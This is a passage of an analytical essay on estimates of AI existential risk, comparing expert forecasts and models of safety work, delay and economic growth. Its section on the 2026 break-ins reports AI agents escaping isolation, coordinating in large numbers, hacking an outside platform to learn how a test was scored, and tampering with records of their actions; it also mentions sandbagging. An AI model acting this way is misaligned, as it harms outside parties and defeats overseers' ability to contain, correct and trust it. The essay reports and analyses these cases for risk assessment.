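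The experts' answers also bear on whether AI will protect people from other dangers. If progress is rapid, AI accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points of risk, which leaves about 5 for everything else. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the AI risk at 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is between 6% and 7%, which again leaves 4 or 5 points for everything else. So the experts do not seem to expect very capable AI to make other catastrophes much rarer. This is only a rough inference, because the difference between two medians is not necessarily the median difference. Some experts also thought AI would be involved in almost any future catastrophe, and they may have counted a pandemic or war as an AI disaster because AI had contributed to it.

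Estimates that count only deaths leave out lock-in, where a bad political order becomes permanent. The median expert gave a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Those countries might become democracies again later, so the forecast is not an estimate of existential risk. But it suggests that estimates of extinction risk miss some of what people fear from AI.

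The highest figures come from individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed publicly, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that he considered the risk from current models low but was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves.

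Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports his estimate alongside others. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes that people survive. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

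Hubinger's 10% covers a decade and Ord's covers a century, but Hubinger is estimating the risk from the arrival of superintelligence, which humanity may face only once. The two could therefore expect a similar total risk and differ mainly on how soon it will come.

Some readers took Hubinger's statement for marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Axios notes that prominent researchers had been saying similar things for years. Their agreement is weak evidence for any particular estimate of the risk, because they know each other's views and there are no past human extinctions to check forecasts against. It is better evidence that people who know the technology in detail do not find the danger absurd.

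### What AI's share implies

Ord's figures show how much AI's share matters. Suppose that AI and all other dangers are independent, so that one does not make the other more or less likely. If a is the risk from AI and b is the risk from everything else, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

With a total of 16.7% and an AI risk of 10%, the risk from everything else is about 7.4%.

| Change | Risk from AI | Risk from everything else | Total |
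|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| Halve the AI risk | 5% | 7.4% | 12.0% |
| Halve every other risk | 10% | 3.7% | 13.3% |
| Remove every other risk | 10% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Remove the AI risk | 0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

Halving the risk from AI does as much good as cutting every other risk by about 69%. This is a powerful reason to work on AI safety, whether or not one expects AI to protect people from other dangers.

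The last two rows of the table show the objection most clearly. If advanced AI eliminated every other risk but carried a 10% risk of its own, people would be less safe this century than they would be without AI, facing only the other 7.4%. Over a longer period, AI could make people safer if its risk occurs only once and the protection lasts. Over two centuries, the cumulative risk would be 14.3% without AI but still 10% with it. If AI only halved the other risks, it would take three centuries for the cumulative risk to be lower with AI than without it. The objection is therefore strongest for people who care mainly about the present century, or who doubt that the protection would last.

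All of this depends on Ord's 10% estimate for AI risk. If that estimate is three times too high and his others are correct, halving the AI risk lowers the total from 10.5% to 8.9%, while halving the other risks lowers it to 6.9%. Someone with that view should put the other dangers first if both tasks are equally difficult. They probably aren't, and the calculation doesn't account for how difficult each one is.

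Treating these risks as independent is also a simplification. Ord points out in *The Precipice Revisited* that language models could make it easier for people to create dangerous pathogens. Few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but as more people become able to, it becomes more likely that one of them will. Part of the pandemic risk therefore comes from AI, so making AI safe would lower both risks.

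### The break-ins of 2026

About four years after the book, Ord revisited his estimates. He thought that existential risk from climate change had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the news about AI was mixed. Language models were not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals by taking actions), so the older scenarios of a scheming machine did not directly apply to them. But the largest companies in the world had begun to race each other. Ord expected that people would build powerful agents out of language models, and companies now run many such agents.

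In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack.

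Faults in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, but they still looked for a way to pass. The Decoder first reported, based on OpenAI's account, that they had gone to Hugging Face to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to learn how the test's scoring worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. One of them coordinated hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

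Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, with limited success. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people and mostly aimed to fool an automated scorer.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the inquiry's scope and could remove confidential material from the report. To read much of the evidence, they had to rely on AI systems that were often unreliable. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or a breach of the company's own systems that continued after the period they studied.

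The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how models from both companies escaped internal tests and hacked outside companies. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real. The company found no attempt at concealment in those cases. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

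These incidents are direct evidence about two of the four ways to survive that Cappelen and colleagues describe. The agents' goals did not keep them within the limits of their tasks, and their developers did not contain them. The agents also organised themselves in large numbers without anyone telling them to. Before 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that AI agents would do this outside a staged experiment.

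The July incidents do not show that the agents were trying to harm people or take power. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their activity dwindled after many of their runs ended. To cause extinction, AI systems would have to survive a determined worldwide effort to stop them, and then kill everyone or make human life impossible. The incidents did not test whether any system could do that.

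How much the incidents should change an estimate of extinction risk depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for an AI catastrophe than in one that is not. If someone started at 10% and thinks such break-ins are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, their estimate should rise to about 18%. If they think the break-ins are equally likely in both worlds, it should stay at 10%. The break-ins might even lower the risk if they frighten companies and governments into taking precautions. Some forecasters in the institute's 2026 survey expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

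### Dissenting views on the size of the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares think risk estimates such as 10% are much too low for a world that builds superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can't choose the goals AI systems acquire in training, so a superintelligence would almost certainly pursue something other than human welfare, and people would get no second attempt. They conclude that nobody should build it.

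Their claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so it is hard to compare with most of the figures above. Two people might both accept a 95% chance of extinction if anyone builds it. If one thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody will, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance, they would put the risk of extinction at about 86% and 9.5%. They disagree only about whether people will build superintelligence, but they would sound as if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

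The argument makes human extinction nearly certain only if every step is nearly certain, including the step from losing control of AI to extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, accepts much of the argument. Axios quotes him as expecting people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. But he went on to say that most people "could die", which allows for some people surviving and for better alignment methods arriving in time.

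In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories and laws had to change with it. They reject the picture of AI as a new kind of being, and expect people to keep control of it by familiar means, such as monitoring it, limiting what it can access and building in ways to stop it. They worry about misuse and accidents, but would deal with these mainly by making society more resilient. They do not think predictions of superintelligence are a sound basis for policy.

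The events of July partly support both sides of this dispute. Better isolation might have prevented the break-in, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and engineers know how to improve it. But AI coordinated on a large scale to get round safeguards, which electricity has never done. Familiar safeguards such as isolation also take time to put in place, so they depend on AI improving slowly enough for institutions to keep up.

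Brookings also argued for patience in July 2025. It accepted that building superintelligence before solving alignment would be extremely risky, but said there was plenty of time and policymakers should deal with more urgent harms. Part of its evidence was that AI agents were nowhere near able to do AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That evidence has not held up since, and by September 2026 Axios was describing dramatic advances within a single year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and capacity to speed up AI research. Present harms may still deserve priority, but not because the larger danger is far off.

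AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of automated systems on society, objects to using expert polls to estimate the risk of extinction. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that polls about an unprecedented event collect personal opinions, which people then use in calculations as if they were measured frequencies, like that of heads in coin tosses. In such calculations, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by an enormous number of future people, will outweigh any present injustice. Loi and his colleagues also object that assuming superintelligence is coming means treating a choice citizens could make as a fact they must adapt to. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the 2023 survey similarly complain that speculation about the future distracts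 people from discrimination and threats to privacy and labour rights.

Loi and colleagues are right that the estimates look more exact than they are. But the lack of measured frequencies does not make the risk small, and a government that ignores the danger is also guessing at its probability. They also argue that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. Few surveys cover this route to disaster. If it is plausible, accountability for today's AI would help against later disasters as well as present harms. AlgorithmWatch itself hopes to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives", which is very close to long-run risk management.

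A different challenge accepts that the danger is enormous but puts something else first. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argues that an intelligence can destroy civilisation only through the things it controls, such as weapons or biotechnology. People already control these things, so human misuse will threaten civilisation before any superintelligence does. Sotos models this with N people who could each end civilisation, and who each have a probability P of doing so in any year. The time by which civilisation has an even chance of having ended is

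median lifetime = ln(0.5) / [N × ln(1 − P)]

With 3,000 such people and a one-in-a-million yearly chance for each, the median lifetime is 231 years. With 30,000 people, it is 23 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than one of these people would shorten the 231 years by 28 days and the 23 years by less than seven hours.

The result depends on treating a superintelligence as one more person. Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, equal to the risk from 50,000 people in the model. Adding it to the original 3,000 people would cut the median lifetime from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that the world is likely to have 50,000 people able to end civilisation before it has software with the goal of killing everyone. Even then, adding the superintelligence would roughly halve civilisation's median remaining lifetime, from about 14 years to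 7. Each person's one-in-a-million annual chance of ending civilisation is also an assumption, and doubling it would halve the 231 years.

The argument is stronger as a claim about which danger comes first. Sotos expects the earliest threat to come from people who use "savant" software, which far exceeds human ability in only one or a few fields. Such software must exist before superintelligence does, because a superintelligence would have to be at least as good in almost every field. Hendrycks and colleagues would count a pandemic engineered with this software as malicious use of AI, while Ord's table would list it under engineered pandemics. Some of the dispute over whether AI or biotechnology is the larger danger is therefore about how to classify the same event.

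Sotos would spend the money on making dangerous technologies harder for anyone to misuse. That would hinder terrorists immediately, and might later delay a hostile AI that still needed laboratories and materials. It would do less against an AI that could find a way to cause harm that nobody had thought to guard against.

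## Is making AI safe a new ability, or only the removal of a hazard?

Work that makes AI safer lowers the chance that AI destroys humanity. Whether it also leaves humanity better at managing risk depends on what would have happened without that work. People might have built the same AI carelessly, built it later, or never built it.

### Ten centuries with and without AI

The numbers in this example are invented. Without advanced AI, humanity faces a 7% existential risk in each of ten centuries, which gives it a 48% chance of surviving them all. If people build advanced AI at the start, they also run a one-off risk of 30% if they have shaped it badly, or 5% if they have shaped it well. With a for the one-off risk and s for the risk in each century afterwards,

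chance of surviving ten centuries = (1 − a)(1 − s)^10

The result depends on whether AI lowers the later risk, and on whether it does so only when people have shaped it well.

| | Any AI lowers later risk to 1% | Later risk stays at 7% | Only well-shaped AI lowers it to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Badly shaped AI | 63% | 34% | 34% |
| Well-shaped AI | 86% | 46% | 86% |
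| Gain from shaping, in percentage points | 23 | 12 | 52 |

If AI lowers later risk whether it is shaped well or badly, even badly shaped AI is better than none over ten centuries, although it doesn't catch up until the sixth. If later risk stays at 7%, even well-shaped AI is worse than none, because people have run an extra 5% risk and got no protection.

Shaping AI raises the chance of surviving its arrival from 70% to 95%, which multiplies the final chance of survival by 1.36. The multiplier is the same whether any AI, well or badly shaped, lowers later risk or later risk stays at 7%. In both cases, shaping removes a hazard but adds no ability. In the first case, badly shaped AI would also have provided the protection, as long as people survived its arrival. In the second, AI provides no protection against later risk. The gain is worth more percentage points in the first case only because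 the survivors face less later risk.

Shaping AI adds an ability when it lowers the later risk. The safer arrival then multiplies the chance of survival by 1.36, and the safer centuries that follow multiply it by a further 1.87. Together they add 52 percentage points, but there is no unique way to divide that gain between them. Counting the safer arrival first gives it 12 points and the new ability 40, while counting it second gives it 23 and the new ability 29.

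Well-shaped AI has to reduce later risk only slightly for humanity to be better off than with no AI. Over ten centuries, lowering that risk from 7% to just under 6.5% is enough, whereas badly shaped AI has to lower it to about 3.6%. But AI could also raise later risk. Rethink Priorities points out that even aligned AI might speed up other dangerous technologies, such as bioengineering. If well-shaped AI raised later risk to 10%, humanity would have a 33% chance of survival, slightly worse than with badly shaped AI that left later risk at 7%.

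### Choosing the comparison

An individual safety researcher can't stop anyone from building advanced AI. The companies will carry on if she changes career, so she should compare AI made with her help to AI made without it.

In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the chance that the first AI systems people could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. He puts it at 50% if companies do only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, and at 20% with the amount they do now. He also imagines thirty years without further AI progress, and guesses a 5% chance each of destruction by biological weapons, nuclear weapons and social decline, or about 14% in total. On his numbers, the additional safety work removes 30 percentage points of risk, but AI is still more dangerous than thirty years without further progress. He calls the figures for those thirty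 years "fake numbers", but someone with estimates like these could consistently think that safety work has achieved a lot and that AI has made the world less safe.

A leading AI company has more influence than a researcher, so it has less excuse for taking AI's arrival as given. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reports on the document setting out the values of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic believes that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, and concludes that developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Even if it is right that powerful AI is coming, a company at the frontier can attract investment and push its rivals to move faster. If it does, it should compare its AI with AI that arrives later.

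In the invented example, suppose people wait a century, then build well-shaped AI that lowers later risk to 1%. Their chance of surviving the ten centuries is 81%, compared with 86% if they build well-shaped AI now and 63% if they build badly shaped AI now. Comparing waiting with building now is right for anyone whose decision affects the date, including a safety researcher whose results also make AI more capable.

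Governments acting together might be able to prevent advanced AI altogether, so they should consider that option. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the belief that some company will inevitably build human-level AI gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The essay *On Inevitability* points out that almost anything becomes inevitable over a long enough period, including human extinction. That doesn't mean people should cause extinction now. This is a good reason to keep comparing against a future without advanced AI, though it doesn't show that governments could enforce a ban.

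Governments might also fail to do what they could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a standard example of this problem. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper. The best outcome is that she agrees and writes the comments, but if she agrees, she will never write them and the student will get no job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. Possibilists think she ought to agree because she could write the comments, while actualists think she ought to decline because she wouldn't write them.

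A group of governments could be in the professor's position. Suppose AI would do nothing about other dangers, as in the middle column of the table. A ban that holds gives humanity a 48% chance, strict safety rules give it 46%, and a ban that soon collapses, after which somebody builds AI in a hurry, gives it 34%. A possibilist would choose the ban, and an actualist who expected it to collapse would choose the rules. Governments that are unsure whether they would keep to the ban should prefer it only if they think it has more than a five in six chance of holding. The analogy is imperfect because a coalition, unlike the professor, can fail through the fault of one member, but that seems to make the actualist's caution more reasonable.

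### What different kinds of work add

"Shaping AI" includes very different kinds of work. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, covers technical methods for detecting deceptive AI, restrictions on hardware, agreements between powerful countries, and how to use safe AI well once it exists. Some of this work mainly lowers the one-off risk, while other work is more likely to affect the centuries afterwards.

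Alignment research mostly lowers the one-off risk, but it also adds to humanity's ability to manage risk if AI would otherwise be unreliable as a defence. Alexander worries that a misaligned system might "sandbag" safety research, pretending to work on it while deliberately failing. A system could do the same when asked to design a vaccine or check a treaty. Alignment research that prevented this would make many other defences more dependable, as in the right-hand column of the table.

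Alignment is only one of the premises behind the hope that AI will protect people from other dangers. Alignment research may help with some of the others, but it could also hinder them. Rethink Priorities notes that developers might have to give up some of an AI's capability to make it safe, which would leave it less able to deal with other dangers. Suppose, in the invented example, that precautions cut the one-off risk from 30% to 5%, but the restricted AI lowers later risk only to 4% per century instead of 1%. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then 63%, almost the same as with the badly shaped AI.

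Limits on misuse usually count as removing a hazard, although the hazard continues for as long as the AI is available. If a model would help terrorists make pathogens, withholding that knowledge might keep later risk at 7% per century instead of 10%, but 7% is only the risk that people would have faced without AI. Screening DNA orders can prevent the same AI-assisted attack, but it counts as a new ability because it also stops a buyer who learned everything from textbooks.

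Some limits on AI protect an ability that people already have. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. AI-generated propaganda would be a risk factor if it left health officials and the public unable to agree on whether there was an epidemic. Preventing this would help against many dangers, as long-run risk management does, but people would be no better at responding than if the propaganda had never existed.

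Protective tools, such as early-warning systems and verified software, give people new abilities directly. But someone who speeds up a tool that companies would have built anyway adds only the benefit of having it sooner. Suppose a set of tools lowers risk from 7% to 1% per century, and a charity makes it available six months earlier. If the risk is constant over time, the charity reduces total risk by only about 0.03 percentage points.

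AI governance is harder to classify because it covers so much. A rule that developers must test a model before releasing it removes a hazard. So does a law that stops one faction from seizing control of a powerful AI. This second hazard may be large. Alexander thinks that if AI doesn't eliminate humanity, there is a 30% chance that humanity's potential will be permanently limited, for instance by AI that is aligned to a regime with abhorrent values. Alignment research can do little about such a regime. Governance adds a wider ability if the inspectors, treaties or emergency powers that people create for AI also work against the next dangerous technology.

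### Does safety share the credit for what AI does later?

An advocate of safety research might object that this sorting is unfair. If AI has to be safe before it can protect anyone, the people who made it safe should share the credit for what it does afterwards.

Suppose a town's fire engine has bad brakes. If the town uses it anyway, it crashes on 30 of every 100 trips and reaches the other 70 fires. After a mechanic repairs the brakes, it reaches 95, so the town can fight 25 more fires. If the town had instead kept the engine in the garage until it was fixed, the same repair would add 95. If the engine has no working pump, the repair adds none. It still removes a hazard to the crew and other people on the road, but the town is no better at putting out fires.

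The precondition argument is right that other people's contributions needn't reduce the mechanic's. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the "share-of-the-total" view, on which each contributor to a joint result gets a fixed fraction of the credit. He thought people should look at the difference each act makes. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post that defends him, gives the example of a debate that a speaker wins by two judges' votes to one. The speaker and the two judges who voted for her are each fully responsible for the win, because each was necessary for it.

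In Parfit's example, four rescuers can save a hundred people only if all four take part. One of the rescuers could instead save fifty other people alone. If he counted only a quarter of the hundred as his share, he would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred would die. Similarly, a safety researcher whose work was necessary for AI's later benefits could count all of those benefits as a result of her work. So could the engineers who made the AI capable and the officials who put it to use. Their totals would add up to far more than the actual benefit, so nobody should sum them.

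But safety is often not strictly necessary for people to benefit from AI. If AI lowers later risk whether or not it is shaped well, people have a 70% chance of reaching its benefits with badly shaped AI and a 95% chance with well-shaped AI. The researchers can take credit for that increase, which the table already includes. To claim more, they have to show that people would not have built or used AI at all without their work.

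If that is true, they must also take responsibility for AI's dangers, and their work should be compared with a world without advanced AI. In that world humanity's chance is 48%. Their work has raised it to 86% if AI lowers later risk, but lowered it to 46% if AI doesn't, because they made it acceptable to build something that people were better off without.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take this worry much further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, where a fall would break a few bones, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher, so her fall would kill her. They argue that AI safety could work the same way. If AI is sure to fail eventually, and more powerful AI does more damage when it fails, then a measure that postpones the first failure makes it worse. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least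 10,000 deaths.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, for three reasons. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits their reliability. Preventing every disaster takes far more precision than causing one. And even if AI helped defenders as much as it increased the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief period of greater danger could be enough for a disaster. They accept that the argument doesn't apply to some measures. These are like handles fixed to a rock face, which make a climber less likely to fall and also let her catch herself if she does.

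Their conclusion conflicts with *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), which calls safety research "robustly positive" because it lowers existential risk and is unlikely to backfire. McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. If so, safety research is worth doing because it could help humanity reach that point. But the argument against it is stronger if every new generation of AI brings a fresh risk.

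Even then, withholding safety measures helps only if an early failure makes later ones less likely or less severe. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village means that the first place destroyed is a town, but it would be absurd to let the village die for that reason. They admit that safety work is hard to assess if disaster is coming anyway, and suggest that such work might bring the disaster forward by attracting more investment. The research most likely to be harmful is therefore the kind that makes AI acceptable to investors and the public without making it much less dangerous. The argument doesn't show that safety research is harmful in general.

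### Does the label matter?

Someone who wants to minimise existential risk may see no point in these distinctions. McAleese treats total existential risk as the quantity to reduce, whatever its source, so a one-percentage-point reduction is worth the same whether it comes from removing a hazard or gaining a new ability. Parfit later moved towards a similarly simple view of individual choices. His 1984 work held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew the claim that people ever need to appeal to the effects of what they do together. On this approach, a researcher can ask how much her own work changes the total risk without deciding whether it adds an ability or removes a hazard.

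As a rule for choosing between two projects with known effects, this seems right. The label is more useful when people don't know the effects, or haven't settled how far ahead to look. Start again from badly shaped AI that leaves later risk at 7%. One project cuts the one-off risk from 30% to 5%. Another leaves the one-off risk alone but cuts the later risk from 7% to about 4.1% per century. Over ten centuries they are equally good:

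| Chance of surviving | 1 century | 10 centuries | 30 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 65% | 34% | 8% |
| Hazard removal | 88% | 46% | 11% |
| New ability | 67% | 46% | 20% |

Anyone concerned mainly with people alive today should strongly prefer removing the hazard, while anyone concerned with the very long run should prefer the new ability. A complete calculation of total risk would give the same result without needing to distinguish the two. But real estimates usually cover a single century and a list of known dangers, so they tend to undervalue an ability that would also help later or against dangers not on the list.

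The distinction also affects what governments should do once AI is safe. If making AI safe only removes a hazard, they still need to prepare for pandemics and nuclear war as seriously as before, and it would be a mistake to move money from that work into AI. If it has also made people better at handling those dangers, some of the older programmes may become unnecessary, but officials would need evidence that the other risks had fallen, not just a successful alignment test.

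The distinction between adding an ability and removing a hazard matters most when deciding whether to build advanced AI. A company might truthfully tell a government that its safety team has cut its next model's risk from 30% to 5%. The government still needs to know whether the model will reduce any other danger by enough to justify the remaining 5%.

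## Is it safer to reach advanced AI sooner, later or never?

Delaying advanced AI would leave people exposed for longer to any other dangers it could protect them from, but if AI is itself the main danger, the delay may protect them better than anything AI could do. The best date for its arrival depends on what people would do with the extra time and what else they would invent during it.

### The order of arrival

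Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) addresses the question by comparing superintelligence with nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive it without a superintelligence's help and then survive the arrival of superintelligence too. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help people survive nanotechnology. Bostrom therefore thought people would minimise the overall risk by developing superintelligence as soon as they could do so with great care. He returned to the order of arrival in *Superintelligence* (2014), and McAleese calls putting AI first the "reordering" strategy.

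Suppose AI would carry a 20% existential risk if it arrived now. Suppose also that another technology would carry a 10% risk if people faced it alone, but 1% if AI helped them.

| Order | Risk from AI | Risk from the other technology | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 20% | 1% | 79.2% |
| AI second, no safer than now | 20% | 10% | 72% |
| AI second, somewhat safer | 12% | 10% | 79.2% |
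| AI second, much safer | 5% | 10% | 85.5% |

Developing AI second improves the chance of surviving both technologies only if the delay brings the AI risk below 12%. The argument also assumes that AI makes the other technology safer. If AI instead gave more people access to that technology and raised its risk to 15%, the chance of surviving both with AI first would be 68%, which is lower than if the other technology came first and the AI risk stayed the same.

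In this example, a delay doesn't lower the chance of survival if it ends before the other technology arrives. If a year's work cuts the AI risk from 20% to 19% and AI still comes first, the chance of survival rises to 80.2%. Nobody knows when the other technology will arrive, so people have to weigh that gain against the chance that the technology arrives during the year. On these numbers, waiting the year is worthwhile unless that chance is above about 14%.

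### What a year of delay buys

In 2022, McAleese roughly estimated how much existential risk a delay in building superintelligence would remove and how much it would add. A superintelligence built that year might have carried a 50% risk, and each year of alignment research might reduce that by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about fifty years. During a delay, humanity would still face natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, but Ord's estimates for these add up to about 0.003% per year. On these figures, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added, and even a thousand years of waiting would add only about 3 percentage points.

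New technologies are a larger worry. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, combine to about 8% for the century, nearly as much as his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that delaying AI tends to lower total risk if AI is the larger danger, and to raise it if the other dangers are larger.

But the best date depends on how fast the AI risk is falling, not on how large it is. If research could not reduce a 50% risk, waiting a year would achieve nothing. McAleese expects a year of research to reduce the AI risk by one percentage point. If the 8% risk from other technologies is spread evenly over the century, a year's delay adds about 0.08 points, a twelfth as much. On these figures, the case for waiting is clearer than McAleese concludes, at least until research slows down a great deal. The figures are guesses, though, and the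 result depends most on the estimate of one point a year.

Delay could also make AI itself more dangerous. If computer chips keep improving while AI research is paused, many more organisations will be able to afford superintelligence when the delay ends, including some too small to employ a safety team. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang, and suggests slowing hardware progress as well. Slowing the other dangerous technologies would help too, because people could then work longer on alignment without facing those technologies first.

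Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, from 2021, treats the choice of date as a balance between two rates. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) Each year of waiting exposes humanity to background risk, and each year makes AI safer. People should launch when the second effect no longer outweighs the first. If the AI risk starts at p and falls at a continuous rate g, the background risk is b per year, and AI ends the background risk when it arrives, the best waiting time is

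t = (1/g) × ln[p(b + g)/b]

Suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, so that g is about 0.105. With a background risk of 0.1% per year, people should wait 29 years, until the AI risk is just under 1%. With a background risk of 1% per year, they should wait about eight years and accept an AI risk of almost 9%.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that it would be rational for selfish people who want to survive to accept even larger risks, because they have less to lose than humanity does. Safety techniques could then backfire by making the gamble attractive to them sooner.

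### Does getting richer make people safer?

Economists have asked a broader version of the question, about technology and growth in general. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, modelled an economy in which some people produce goods and others produce safety. Existential risk rises with the amount of goods, C, and falls with the amount of safety, H:

risk = constant × C^ε / H^β

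The exponents ε and β set how strongly consumption and safety affect the risk. If the exponents are equal, doubling both leaves the risk unchanged, so risk falls only if safety grows faster than consumption.

Aschenbrenner argues that economic growth eventually makes humanity safer. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, while a richer life is worth more to the person who might lose it. As a society gets richer, it should therefore move workers and scientists from making goods to making people safe. Risk first rises with wealth and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve, which economists have also proposed for pollution. Faster growth makes the near future more dangerous but makes risk start falling sooner. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes, Aschenbrenner says that this shrinks "the area under the risk curve", which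 is the total risk.

Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but makes two main objections in *High risk, low reward*. The first is that the model treats consumption as the source of risk. That fits climate change, because people burn fuel in order to consume, but the dangers that worry most writers on existential risk come from advances in AI and biology. Technology also helps produce both goods and safety, so a result about consumption may not hold for technology. And safety technology can be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also direct one towards it, and Ord thinks researching such systems would be a mistake.

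The second objection is that the model describes what a society should spend on safety, and actual spending may be lower. Every country benefits when one of them prevents a global catastrophe, so each would prefer that the others pay for it. Elections every few years also give politicians little reason to protect people who will live centuries from now.

*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a forum post about the model, partly answers the first objection. A weapon design does no damage until someone builds the weapon, so production may be a better measure of danger than knowledge. This argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons, which need large factories, but less so for AI, because copying a trained model costs almost nothing and the model may be dangerous while its developers are still testing it.

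A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* doubted that wealth would lead to caution, arguing that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that this fear does not fade as they get richer. Another reader, discussing the paper's draft, noticed that its graphs covered hundreds of years, while people who worry about AI usually expect the outcome within 20 to 100 years. In one graph, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. If AI determines humanity's fate within that time, the later decline in risk would come too late to matter.

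In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised the argument so that technology itself could raise the risk, and said they believed the new model met Thorstad's criticism. In its simplest version, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is the yearly risk at each level of technology times the number of years spent there, added up over all levels. Fifty years at a level with a 0.2% yearly risk would add about 10 percentage points, while passing through that level twice as fast would add about 5.

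Stopping is not safe in this model, because people would stay at the same dangerous level of technology forever. Even a constant risk of 0.1% per year would make disaster almost certain within ten thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare stagnation to returning to the technology of 1924 again and again. The world was perhaps safer in 1924, but each time people would have to live through the nuclear crises of the following century, and one would eventually end in disaster.

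Speed alone does not make anyone safe either, because catastrophe is eventually certain at any ordinary speed unless risk falls towards zero. The fuller version therefore adds a government that can give up some consumption for safety. A sensible government would eventually give up enough to bring risk towards zero, provided that the value of extra wealth falls quickly as people get richer. With standard economic assumptions and a present risk of 0.1% per year, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

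That is a small benefit for such a large acceleration. It would disappear if the AI were also badly tested and this added a one-off risk of 1.1%.

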